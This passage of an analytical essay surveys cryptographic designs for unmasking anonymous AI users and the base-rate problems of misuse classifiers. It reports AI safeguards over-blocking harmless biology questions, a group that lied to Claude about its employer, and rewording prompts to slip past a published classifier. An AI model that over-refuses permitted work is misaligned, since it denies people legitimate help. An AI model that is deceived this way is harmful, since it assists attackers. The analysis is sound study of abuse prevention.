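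In tests of a prototype, the trail added 13–16% to the computation on the user's side. If Alice's phone took one second to prepare a credential proof, the trail would add about 0.15 seconds. An AI developer could probably ignore this delay.

Keeping the NGO independent and in operation would be harder. A small organisation that depends on donations could close, lose its key or face a court order to cooperate. If every decryption required one particular NGO and it closed, nobody could unmask the attackers whose requests were in the logs. Three NGOs could instead split the privacy advocate's share so that any two of them could act. Placing them in different countries would make it harder for one government to compel two of them.

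### PAPR's hidden committee

*PAPR*, short for "publicly auditable privacy revocation" (Brorsson, David and colleagues, 2023), divides each user's identity information among the members of a committee. When Alice enrols, the system picks her committee at random, and her software gives each member a part of the information. The authority that may later unmask her does not know who the members are, so it cannot easily conspire with them.

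To unmask Alice, the authority must post a request about her credential on a public bulletin board, since it has no other way to reach the committee. The committee members read the request and respond, and the authority combines their answers. Anyone can see the request, so auditors can check whether the authority has identified the owner of a particular credential.

Each committee is made up of other users of the system, chosen in a way the authority cannot predict. Suppose a service has 10,000 customers, each committee has ten members, and any six can identify a user. If the authority secretly controls 500 of the customers, the chance that it controls six or more members of Alice's committee is about 1 in 360,000. Otherwise, it needs help from committee members it does not control and cannot find privately.

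But ordinary customers are less dependable than courts because they change phones, close accounts and lose interest. If each member had a 40% chance of not responding, about 37% of legitimate requests would fail. In *Publicly Auditable Privacy Revocation in Practice*, Nilsson and Kron (2021) built the system and an app in which people could exchange bitcoin under pseudonyms. They studied the work required of users, the delay before an unmasking, and the point at which earlier unmaskings cause later ones to fail. All three depend on settings like these.

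If an AI developer used PAPR, unmasking would be public, but nobody would have to judge the evidence. Committee members' software would probably respond automatically, because the developer could not expect 10,000 customers to study cyberattack cases. The public notice could also warn a suspect who recognised the credential in it, giving them time to destroy evidence.

Valerie Fetzer and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) developed a system that keeps the search secret from the suspect but leaves an audit trail and produces public statistics. In *Towards Solving Real-World Challenges for Privacy-Preserving Systems*, Fetzer (2024) describes an anonymous committee, whose membership keeps changing, that can check for a valid warrant before giving access to one person's data for a limited period. According to KIT's *Abuse-resistant digital surveillance*, technical and legal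 problems still prevent the system's deployment.

### Accountable tracing

In Kohlweiss and Miers's scheme, the authority can trace people secretly for a time, but it must later reveal whom it could trace and prove that it could not trace anyone else. They reasoned that the risk of exposure would deter mass surveillance, even if it did not prevent every abuse.

Alice receives a new certificate for each period, such as a month. It contains a public key, which her software uses to encrypt her identity in every signature. In a tracing certificate, that key is a disguised version of the authority's key, so the authority can decrypt her identity. In a non-tracing certificate, it is a disguised version of a different key, and nobody can decrypt what it encrypts.

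Raising both parts of a key to the same random power disguises it. In the toy system, the power 3 turns the authority's public key, (2, 13), into (8, 12), and the power 6 turns the non-tracing key, (2, 9), into (18, 3). With keys of realistic size, Alice cannot tell which original key her certificate came from, so she would not know if the authority were tracing her.

If Alice has the tracing certificate, her software might encrypt her number, 8, as (6, 1). The authority computes 6^7 = 3 and divides 1 by 3, which gives 8. If she has the non-tracing certificate, her software might send (13, 9) instead. The same calculation then gives 1, so the authority learns nothing about her.

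When the period of secrecy ends, the authority reveals the random number it used. If it gives Alice the number 6, she can check that 2^6 leaves a remainder of 18 and 9^6 leaves a remainder of 3, so her certificate came from the non-tracing key. The authority cannot produce a similar proof for a tracing certificate. The proof would be worthless if someone had secretly kept the private half of the non-tracing key during setup.

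The authority can also publish statistics while some investigations are still secret. If it puts every certificate's key in a public ledger, it can prove in zero knowledge, for example, that fewer than 20 of 10,000 customers received tracing certificates in a given month, without revealing which customers. Companies already publish transparency reports about government demands for data, but readers have to trust the numbers.

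The main obstacle for AI is that developers often discover misuse after it has happened. Suppose someone uses a model to attack a hospital in January and the developer finds the request in March. If the attacker had a non-tracing certificate in January, nobody can use the request to identify them. The authority could issue a tracing certificate in April and wait for the attacker to return, but it would not know which customer to give it to. It would first need other evidence pointing to a suspect, such as a payment or a seized computer. Giving everyone tracing certificates would turn the system back into ordinary escrow, although customers would eventually find out that they had been traceable.

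Kohlweiss and Miers also describe a version that can trace past requests. Alice and the authority each hold part of the private key that can open her signatures, and Alice gives the authority an encrypted copy of her part. Whenever she renews her certificate, the authority sends her software a disguised ciphertext to decrypt. This normally contains a dummy value, but if the authority wants to trace her, it contains her part of the key. Her software returns the result without being able to tell which one it decrypted. If it was her part of the key, the authority can then open her earlier signatures. The authority must later reveal what it asked her software to decrypt.

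In the hospital case, this would let investigators test suspects but not identify an unknown sender directly. If police had 20 suspects, the authority could recover their keys as they renewed their certificates and try each key on the January request. If police had no suspects, the authority would have to recover everyone's keys. In either case, it could not identify an attacker who never renewed.

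Searching also takes a lot of computation when there are many requests. Kohlweiss and Miers estimate that the work is proportional to the number of messages multiplied by the number of targets, so finding everything that 20 suspects had sent among ten million requests would take about 200 million attempts.

The forward-tracing version's signatures are also large, at 11 to 45 kilobytes each. A developer receiving 10,000 requests a second would collect roughly 10 to 39 terabytes of signatures a day. Kohlweiss and Miers considered their scheme mostly of theoretical interest, though they thought a purpose-built design could be much more efficient. They recommended it only where the alternative was escrow without accountability or no cryptographic protection, because a corrupt authority could still read everything until someone caught it.

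### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who could unmask someone improperly | Whether others would find out | Whether it can open an unknown sender's past request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace key | The key holder | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Threshold opening, two of three | Any two holders | Not if they cooperate privately | Yes |
| Forensic trail | The police, judge and NGO together, or the police and judge if they deceive the NGO | The NGO could notice | Yes |
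| PAPR | The authority, with enough of the committee | Yes, from the public request | Yes, if enough members respond |
| Accountable forward tracing | The authority | Yes, but only later | Only if the sender had a tracing certificate at the time |
| Accountable backward tracing | The authority | Yes, but only later | Only by testing the keys of customers who have since renewed |

The forensic trail fits the hospital case best because investigators start with a request and need a name. The NGO also gives customers some protection while the investigation is secret. Accountable tracing suits cases where police already have a suspect and want to know what that person is doing.

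An AI developer could also combine threshold opening with delayed publication. The holders would record a sealed entry in a public log before each opening and reveal its contents after a fixed period, perhaps a year. This would help the public monitor honest holders, but it would not expose holders who agreed to bypass the log.

### Who could hold the shares?

An AI developer should not need a share of the power to unmask, because the holders already depend on it to bring them each request. Giving it a share would add little protection and reduce the number of outsiders it had to persuade.

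The identity checker is also a poor choice, since it already takes part in the decision to unmask wherever opening a request reveals only a registration number. Krenn and colleagues' 2025 model keeps the identity checker and the trace party fully separate and lets both reuse keys across groups, so one set of trace-key holders could serve several AI developers. That would spread the cost, but a successful theft of the keys would expose customers of all those developers.

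A court has the clearest authority to decide whether a case justifies unmasking, but it may not be able to judge whether a piece of code was meant to attack a hospital. A national cybersecurity agency might be better able to judge that, but such agencies often work closely with the police and intelligence services, so an agency would do little to restrain them if it held a share. A data protection regulator or a civil-liberties group has a stronger reason to object. The civil-liberties group is more independent of government, but it might refuse valid cases because it opposes unmasking in principle.

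Universities and technical organisations could hold keys without having a direct interest in the outcome. The internet's naming system offers a precedent. To unlock the master key that protects it, at least three of seven appointed volunteers from several countries must take part in a filmed ceremony. These volunteers follow a routine procedure, whereas holders of an AI trace key would have to decide whether unmasking was justified in each case.

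The holders would also need to see some of the evidence. An encrypted identity looks the same whether it came from an attack or a question about cancer, so a holder that saw only the ciphertext could not tell whether the developer's account of the prompt was true. A group signature lets a holder check that the prompt belongs to the encrypted identity. But this check requires showing the prompt, which may contain trade secrets or medical details, to every participating holder.

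Spreading shares across countries is the best protection against pressure from one government. Suppose two holders are in the United States, two in the European Union and one in Switzerland, and any three can unmask a customer. American authorities could compel only two of them, so they would need help from at least one foreign holder, which would have to decide whether the request met its own country's standards. He et al. argue that countries with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless their own legal process approves.

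Under this arrangement, the European and Swiss holders could unmask an American customer without any American institution's agreement. A rule requiring agreement from a holder in the customer's own country would prevent this, but the holders may not know the customer's country until they have opened the request. Alice could prove her nationality with each request, but this would shrink her anonymity set.

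The holders will also change over the years, as organisations close or lose the public's trust. The remaining holders can replace all the shares without changing the public key. In the toy system, they add to each share the height of a new line that passes through zero, such as 4*x*. The court's share changes from 10 to 3, the regulator's from 2 to 10 and the civil-liberties group's from 5 to 6, while the secret remains 7. If someone later steals the court's old 10 and combines it with the regulator's new 10, they get 10 instead of the secret. But anyone who collects two of the old shares can still recover the secret, so every holder has to destroy its old share.

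## Writing the conditions for unmasking into the cryptography

When several holders share the trace key, they still decide whom to unmask. Some cryptographers have tried to remove this choice by building the rule into the signature, so that the trace party can open a request only if it breaks the rule. Alice would then rely on mathematics instead of the holders' restraint. But this works only for rules that a computer can check exactly, and few rules about the misuse of AI models can be checked that way.

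### A token for each message

Yusuke Sakai and colleagues proposed message-dependent opening in 2012. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019), the full version of their work, adds a second authority called the admitter. The admitter cannot identify anyone, but it can issue a token for a particular message. To open a signature on that message, the trace party needs both the token and its own key.

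The method relies on identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. In simplified form, the admitter picks a secret number *s* and publishes *P* = *g*^*s*. Alice's software hashes her message *M* to a group element *H*(*M*), picks a random number *r*, and sends *g*^*r*. It then hides her identity with this mask:

*e*(*H*(*M*), *P*)^*r*

The token for *M* is *H*(*M*)^*s*. The trace party can use it to compute the same mask, because of how pairings treat exponents:

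*e*(*H*(*M*)^*s*, *g*^*r*) = *e*(*H*(*M*), *g*)^(*sr*) = *e*(*H*(*M*), *P*)^*r*

A token for any other message gives the wrong mask. Alice's software also encrypts her identity with the trace party's key, so the admitter cannot open signatures alone.

One token opens every signature on its message. Emura and colleagues apply this to Kilian and Petrank's parking garage example. Each driver signs the date on entering, and after a murder the admitter issues a token for that day, which lets the trace party identify everyone who was there. Libert and Joye's *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model* gives a similar example, in which police want to know who used a metro line at a certain time. With threshold opening, the key holders would have to cooperate on each signature separately.

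The most compact scheme by Emura and colleagues has signatures of about 455 bytes, but at a security level that is now too low. Their other scheme avoids an idealised assumption about hash functions, but its signatures take about 10 kilobytes and the admitter can issue only a limited number of tokens. Libert and Joye removed that limit, but their signatures take 68 kilobytes each for a group of a million users.

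### Exact matching and free-form prompts

A token the admitter issues for "Write a program that encrypts every file on the server" does not open a signature on "Write a program that encrypts all files on the server", because the two sentences have different hashes. If each word in an attacker's 20-word prompt has one suitable synonym, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to write it, so nobody could issue tokens for every version in advance.

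After an attack, the admitter could still issue a token for the exact prompt in the developer's logs. But the admitter would first have to read the prompt and decide whether it justified unmasking, as a key holder would. The cryptography does not prevent the admitter from issuing a token for a harmless prompt.

Very common prompts cause the opposite problem. Someone directing a coding agent through an attack might type "continue", as thousands of other customers do, and a token for that prompt would unmask them all. The developer could prevent this by adding a unique number to each request before Alice signs it. But the admitter would then have to approve every opening individually, so the scheme would offer little beyond threshold opening.

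*Report and Trace Ring Signatures* (Fraser and Quaglia) ties permission to unmask to a single signature instead. The signer encrypts her identity for the trace party, then locks the result with a one-time key that only a reporter can recover. When someone reports a signature, the trace party can identify its signer, while others who signed the same message stay anonymous. Fraser and Quaglia note that a message may be malicious in one context and innocuous in another.

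### Signatures that can be opened only for listed content

Message-dependent opening lets the admitter choose at any time which messages can be traced. *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* (Bartusek, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proposes fixing the list of traceable content when the trace party creates its key. The scheme is meant for encrypted messaging and known images of child sexual abuse. The trace party can identify someone who sends a listed image, but it cannot identify the sender of anything else.

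For a list with one item, *x*, the trace party picks a secret number *a* and publishes *A* = *g*^*a* and *B* = *H*(*x*)^*a*. When Alice sends a message *y*, her software picks random numbers *b* and *c* and computes:

*Q* = *g*^*b* · *H*(*y*)^*c* and *S* = *A*^*b* · *B*^*c*

She sends *Q* and encrypts her identity with the key *S*. If *y* is the listed item, *S* equals *Q*^*a*, which the trace party can compute. Otherwise, every possible *S* is equally likely for a given *Q*.

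In the toy system, suppose *a* is 5 and the listed image hashes to 8. The trace party publishes 9 and 16. If Alice sends that image with *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, then *Q* is 13 and *S* is 4, and the trace party recovers *S* by computing 13^5. If she sends a holiday photograph that hashes to 3, *S* is still 4 but *Q* is 18. The trace party computes 18^5 and gets 3 instead of 4, so it cannot decrypt her identity.

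A dishonest trace party might put political cartoons on the list. Bartusek and colleagues therefore have an outside body, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, authorise the list. Alice's software can check that the public key contains only authorised items without learning what they are. The system can also require several bodies to approve each item. The protection then fails only if the trace party and all of these bodies conspire when the key is created.

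This scheme is fast enough to use. Signing and checking each take tens of milliseconds, and a signature is about 3.5 kilobytes. The public key grows with the list, but signing does not slow down. A list of a million items would need a key of at least 32 megabytes.

Adding an item requires a new key, which does not make earlier messages traceable. *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking* (2024) describes another approach for encrypted messaging that also limits moderation to illegal messages but can apply it retrospectively.

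Even for images, a practical system would probably list perceptual hashes rather than exact ones, because they stay the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. Bartusek and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a different picture with the same hash. They also say their approach does not suit misinformation, because people constantly produce new examples and nobody has clear authority to define it. Both of these objections to covering misinformation also apply to malicious prompts.

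An AI developer could list known malware files, but a match would be weak evidence of misuse. Anthropic classes reverse engineering malware as a benign use of Claude Fable 5, because defenders need to understand how it works. A hospital's security team might upload the same file as the criminal who wrote it. Lists work best for material that almost no one may legally possess.

### Rules that decide who is traceable

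*Bifurcated Signatures* (Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) allows more flexible rules. The scheme uses a predicate, a test that outputs 1 or 0. The test can depend on the message, the signer's identity and a further secret fact about the signer or the transaction. The trace party can trace the signature if the result is 0, but nobody can ever trace it if the result is 1.

Alice's software subtracts the test result from 1, multiplies her identity number by the difference, and encrypts the product for the trace party. If her number is 8 and the result is 0, it encrypts 8. If the result is 1, it encrypts 0. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the software applied the test correctly, so Alice cannot make a traceable request untraceable, and a corrupt authority cannot do the reverse.

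Libert and colleagues give the example of anonymous payments. The authorities might want to trace transfers above a certain amount between two particular countries and leave all others untraceable. The amount and the countries stay hidden, so an observer cannot tell whether a payment is traceable. The payer knows this before signing and can decide not to go ahead.

An AI developer could use this for a special exploit-writing service, making every request traceable unless the sender has a credential as an approved penetration tester. Testers would be permanently anonymous, and the developer would not learn which requests came from them. The rule is precise because it depends on which service the request went to and whether the sender has a credential. But it would also make a corrupt tester permanently anonymous.

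If the rule instead depended on what the prompt asked for, Alice's software would have to run a text classifier and prove the result. The scheme can in principle handle very large computations, but Libert and colleagues describe their lattice-based version as only a first demonstration that the idea is possible, and leave a practically efficient one as an open problem.

### Anonymity by contract

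*A Contractual Anonymity System* (Schwartz, Brumley and McCune, 2010) describes RECAP, which enforces rules with trusted hardware instead. The user and the service agree on a contract, a program that labels a message or set of messages "allowed" or "violation". A server holds the trace key in protected hardware, which can prove to both sides what software it is running. The server identifies a user only if the service submits signed messages that the program labels a violation.

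Neither side can change the contract alone. On an ordinary laptop of the time, signing a message took 86 milliseconds, and identifying an offender took about a third of a second once the connection was ready. The main weakness is that someone with enough time and physical access to the hardware might extract the key.

Schwartz and colleagues describe three kinds of contract. One checks for a pattern, such as a malware signature. Another identifies a user if enough other users flag a message. A third relies on the judgement of a named body, such as a law enforcement agency, so the hardware guarantees only that that body made a decision, not that the decision was good. Schwartz and colleagues say explicitly that they did not try to write a "morality function".

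Rules that cover several messages are harder to enforce. Suppose a contract allows a user to send either of two suspicious words but not both. If the service receives one message with each word, it cannot determine whether the same person sent them. To check, RECAP's server can open the signatures inside the protected hardware and group the messages by sender. An AI developer looking for attacks split into harmless-looking steps would have to submit many innocent requests to this process.

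Lacan, Takada and colleagues' anonymous network that uses traceable signatures, defines a contract more strictly. The contract must be a public rule that anyone can compute efficiently and that always gives the same answer for the same message. This allows a ban on any word on a published blocklist but excludes rules that are ambiguous or depend on a secret. The recipient publishes each version of its contract in a directory, and a change cannot affect sessions that have already begun.

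Takada and colleagues chose this restriction because a recipient could use a vague rule as an excuse to unmask people. They mention an extension in which verifiers judge messages themselves, but say this would make it harder to hold recipients responsible for false accusations.

Because anyone can check a Lacan contract immediately, the network can require recipients to report a violation within a fixed time, such as a day. An AI developer, which may not discover an attack for months, would need much longer.

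### Misuse policies are not contracts

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. One of the middle categories, "high-risk dual use", includes developing exploits and breaking into systems, which are crimes in some cases and ordinary work for penetration testers in others. Anthropic says the difference depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Users may leave this information out of the prompt or lie about it, as the Chinese state-sponsored group did when it told Claude that it worked for a security firm.

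Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. People with harmful aims can therefore present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

A developer could make its policy precise by defining a violation as any request that scores above 0.9 on a particular classifier. If it published the classifier and specified how to round its calculations, the rule would probably meet Lacan's definition. But the rule would depend on the score, not the user's intent, and the cryptography would enforce the classifier's mistakes as reliably as its correct answers. An attacker could also run the published classifier privately and reword a prompt until it passed.

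Developers have reason to keep such details private. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it included hidden safeguards against using the model to develop other frontier models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and that it can target hidden ones more narrowly. After users objected, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, but told Fortune (2026) that people might see more false positives while it refined them. Telling users that a safeguard has acted still reveals much less than publishing how it works.

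Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, because its classifiers have a "safety margin" and let through only requests that look very clearly safe. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and an update in August reduced these blocks by about 85%. Sending a blocked biology question to a less capable model inconveniences the user. If the same classifier decided whom to unmask, a student asking about a virus could lose her anonymity because Anthropic had chosen to be cautious.

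### Ten thousand innocent suspects

Even a very accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent people if serious misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags 99 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones. Of the roughly 10,100 people flagged, about 1% are guilty:

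99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098

Reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last malicious user:

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Number of innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 91% |

The result depends heavily on what counts as misuse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that about 8% of queries to deployed models are malicious. At that rate, about 99% of the queries flagged by the same classifier would be malicious. But unmasking is meant for serious cases that are rare, such as an attack on a hospital, and a flag is weakest as evidence when the misuse is rare.

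Published error rates are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's improved classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous version. These figures include any correct flags, but almost all real traffic is presumably innocent.

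They are also measured per exchange, not per person. If Alice sends 1,200 requests in a month and each has a 0.05% chance of being falsely flagged, her chance of at least one false flag is about 45%. At the earlier rate, it would be about 99%. People who work on sensitive subjects are likely to be flagged more often, so most programmers would have a lower risk than Alice and some chemists a much higher one.

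*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. An average error rate for all users would hide the higher risk of false flags for the experts a developer most wants to serve.

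Studies of other detectors have found the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare.

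### What a flag can justify

Cunningham and colleagues screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and send about 10% of that traffic to a more accurate one. The first classifier can make more mistakes because its flags don't block anything. An escrow system could likewise treat a flag as a reason to look more closely.

A person could review the flagged requests without knowing who sent them. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 10,100 users would take about 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's working time. If the reviewer judged 99% of cases correctly, about 98 malicious users and 100 innocent ones would remain, so unmasking everyone left would still expose more innocent users than malicious ones. A second reviewer reading the same prompts might make the same mistakes.

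A flag alone can therefore justify refusing a request, sending it to a less capable model, asking a person to review it, or keeping the encrypted identity for longer, but not unmasking the user, whatever standard of suspicion the law sets for other evidence. The trace party should also require evidence from outside the conversation, such as code on the hospital's server that matches what the model wrote. If such a match would occur by chance for one innocent user in 10,000, requiring it would reduce the 10,000 wrongly flagged users to about one.

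## Penalties that need no unmasking

A wrongful unmasking cannot be undone, whereas a developer that wrongly cuts off a customer can restore her access the next day. Some cryptographers have therefore tried to design systems with no trace party, which can limit, fine or ban users whose names nobody can recover. *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, an early paper in this field, argues that letting a third party end a user's privacy at any time is too strong a punishment for misbehaviour.

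### Deposits and one-use tickets

The anonymous payment proposal *ZK API Usage Credits* uses deposits to keep users honest. Davide Crapis and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published it in February 2026. To join, Alice picks a secret number *k* and pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money under fixed rules. The contract adds a hash of *k* to a public list of depositors. Her software then numbers her requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each number is a ticket she may use once.

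With every request, Alice proves in zero knowledge that she is on the list and can afford the ticket. Her ticket number *i* must satisfy:

(*i* + 1) · *C* ≤ *D* + *R*

Here *C* is the maximum price of a request, *D* is the user's deposit and *R* is the total of her refunds so far. The developer learns what a request costs only after the model has answered, so it charges the maximum first and then signs a refund for the difference. Suppose Alice deposits $100 and the maximum price is 50 cents. Without refunds, she could make 200 requests. If each request costs 20 cents, she gets 30 cents back each time and can make 498. The developer never sees *i* or *R*, either of which would help it link her requests.

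A rate-limiting nullifier deters Alice from using a ticket twice. Her software hashes *k* and the ticket number to get a number *a*, hashes her prompt to get *x*, and sends *x* along with:

*y* = *k* + *a* · *x*

It also sends a hash of *a*, called the nullifier, which is the same whenever she uses that ticket. Her zero-knowledge proof shows that she calculated *y* and the nullifier correctly. The formula describes a straight line whose height at zero is her secret, *k*, like the line that divides a trace key among several holders. Anyone with two points on the line can calculate *k*, but one point is not enough.

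In this example, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, Alice's secret *k* is 37, and *a* is 11. If her prompt hashes to *x* = 5, *y* is 37 + 11 · 5 = 92. If she reuses the ticket for a prompt that hashes to 8, *y* is 37 + 11 · 8 = 125, which leaves 24. The developer notices the repeated nullifier and compares the points (5, 92) and (8, 24). Between them, *x* rises by 3 and *y* changes by −68, which leaves 33, so the slope *a* is 33 / 3 = 11. Alice's secret is therefore 92 − 11 · 5 = 37.

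Anyone who learns *k* can claim the deposit. They can also compute the nullifiers of Alice's other tickets and find all her requests in the developer's logs, so if she cheats, she loses her unlinkability as well as her money. An honest user could lose both by accident. If Alice's software restored an old backup and lost its record of which tickets it had used, it could reuse one for a new prompt and reveal her secret. Resending the same prompt with the same ticket is harmless, because it gives the same point.

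### A fine that nobody collects

A computer can detect with certainty that someone has used a ticket twice, but not that a prompt is part of an attack. Crapis and Buterin therefore add a second deposit, which the developer can destroy if a request breaks its usage policy. The developer cannot keep the money, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations. The blockchain records the offending request's nullifier and any evidence the developer posts, so outsiders can see how often the developer destroys deposits.

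The developer still decides alone who has broken the rules, and the proposal gives users no way to appeal. A developer that gains nothing from a false accusation may still make one because its classifier is inaccurate. Outsiders can count the fines, but they would usually have to read the prompts to judge whether the fines were justified, and publishing a prompt could expose its sender.

A fine also does little to deter a rich attacker. If a criminal gang expects a $500,000 ransom and the developer catches one offender in ten, the deposit would have to be $5 million for the average fine to match the gain. A $1,000 deposit would be a minor expense for the gang but would keep out many students.

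To impose a fine under the published design, the developer gives the contract only a nullifier, which is supposed to hide the depositor. The proposal does not explain how the contract then finds the right deposit to destroy.

Other engineers raised further problems in the discussion below the proposal. A former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that a dishonest developer could overstate what a request cost, and that an anonymous customer could not dispute the refund without identifying herself. He suggested charging fixed prices for a few sizes of answer, which he estimated would add 20–40% to costs. He also showed that in one version of the design the developer could follow a customer's encrypted balance from request to request. Crapis then added a step that disguises the balance with each request.

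### Tokens and anonymous credits

Privacy Pass limits usage without a deposit or a blockchain. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how Privacy Pass could control AI agents that visit websites. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, wants to block one abusive user of an AI service without blocking everyone else. An AI developer could use the same method for its own customers. The identity checker would give each customer, say, 100 tokens an hour. Alice would spend one token on each request, and the developer would reject any token it had seen before.

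The issuer uses a blind signature to sign each token without seeing it. In a toy version where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33, the issuer signs a number by raising it to the secret power 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3. Alice's token is 5. She picks the random number 2, computes 5 · 2^3 = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7^7 and returns the remainder, 28, which Alice divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. When she spends the token, the developer checks that 14^3 leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the developer sees only 5 and 14, so they cannot match the spent token to Alice's signing request even by comparing records.

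In Cloudflare's tests, signing a token took a server 2.7 milliseconds and checking one took 0.04 milliseconds. But once Alice has her tokens, nobody can cancel them. If the developer decides that a request is part of an attack, it can refuse that request, but it cannot recognise the sender's remaining tokens or tell the issuer which user should get no more.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) reduce the computation needed to issue tokens. Alice receives one credential and derives up to, say, 1,000 unlinkable tokens from it herself. Issuing the credential took Cloudflare's server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens of the fastest conventional type Cloudflare tested. Alice can also use several tokens at once. But like ordinary tokens, an ARC credential cannot be revoked.

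*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2025) describes a scheme, ACT, that does allow revocation. Suppose Alice has a token worth 1,000 credits and a request costs 30. She reveals the token's nullifier and the amount she is spending, and proves that her balance will not fall below zero. The developer then signs a new token for the remaining 970 credits without seeing the balance or being able to recognise the token later. The developer can cut her off by refusing to issue the new token, as Schlesinger explains in his slides on *Anonymous Credit Tokens*.

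This lets the developer add up weak signals without linking requests. Cloudflare suggests counting suspicious requests more heavily toward a limit, so that a likely attacker reaches it sooner. Daily pseudonyms would not allow a monthly limit, but the developer could enforce one this way without knowing which requests came from the same person.

Withholding the new token works only if the developer spots the problem before it finishes handling the request. A classifier can do that, but an investigation that begins months later cannot, because by then the customer has exchanged the old token for others that nobody can connect to it. Alice also has to wait for each new token before sending her next request, so a coding agent that works on several tasks in parallel would need several tokens.

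Spending credits takes about 1.8 milliseconds of the server's time, so a developer receiving 10,000 requests a second would need about 18 processor cores. A bigger obstacle is that both ARC and ACT require whoever checks a credential to hold the issuer's secret key. If an independent identity checker issued the credentials, it would have to share its key with the developer or use a slower version of the credentials that anyone can check.

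### What the standards cover

*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) separates the two roles. An "anchor" vouches for the user, and a "moderator" controls access. If Alice's bank were the anchor and the developer the moderator, she could exchange the bank's endorsement for a credential from the developer, which would learn only that one of the anchors it trusts had vouched for her. The developer could then raise or lower her access as she used the service. It would accept each endorsement only once, so she could not reuse one to wipe out a bad record. Schlesinger and colleagues want users to stay anonymous even if the anchor and moderator work together and have a quantum computer.

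MoLE grew out of a workshop at Cloudflare's London office in May 2026, according to Schlesinger (2026). The participants mainly wanted to spare web users repeated tests such as CAPTCHAs, and they decided that this goal also covered AI agents in browsers. Cloudflare is developing the protocol with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026).

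Of these schemes, only basic Privacy Pass tokens have a finished IETF standard. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group has adopted ARC, but the IETF's *Privacy Pass (privacypass) Internet Drafts* still listed it as a draft in March 2026. The February 2026 drafts of ACT were individual proposals due to expire on 17 August. MoLE's July drafts are also individual proposals, and the IETF has given MoLE a mailing list but not a working group.

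Websites can already use a hashed user ID to act against one account behind a shared AI agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). This is easier to introduce than new cryptography, but it makes each user's requests linkable, as OpenAI's safety identifiers do.

### Proving that someone else is banned

Anonymous blocklists let a service ban someone for an old request without learning who sent it. Nymble, designed at Dartmouth College in 2007, gave users a series of tickets, one for each short period of the day. If a website complained about a ticket, a manager gave the website a secret number that let it compute that user's later tickets and reject them. The website could not compute earlier tickets, because that would have required reversing a hash function. The ban ended when the day's tickets did. The two organisations that ran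 the system could identify users if they worked together.

BLAC removed the need to trust these organisations by making customers prove they are not banned. Each request carries a random number and a tag, which is a scoped pseudonym with that number as its scope. To ban the sender, the developer adds both to a public list. From then on, every customer must prove that none of the listed tags came from their secret.

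In the toy system for scoped pseudonyms, which keeps remainders after division by 23, a scope that hashes to 3 gave Bob the pseudonym 2 and Alice 13. Suppose Bob sends a malicious request with a random number that hashes to 3 as its scope, and the developer puts his tag, 2, on the list. Alice divides her 13 by 2 to get 18, raises this to a secret random power, such as 4, and sends the result, which is also 4. She then proves in zero knowledge that she used the secret in her credential. Bob would have to divide 2 by 2 to get 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power, so the developer rejects anyone whose result is 1. Alice's random power hides the 13, so her proof does not help the developer link her requests.

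This kind of ban still applies after Bob gets a new daily pseudonym at midnight, because he still has to prove that the secret in his credential did not produce the listed tag. He can escape the ban only by getting a credential with a different secret, so the identity checker has to limit each person to one secret. If the checker gave Bob a new secret whenever he reported a lost phone, he could escape the ban by reporting one. The checker could instead require him to restore the old secret from a backup, but honest customers without a backup might then have to wait for their old credentials to expire.

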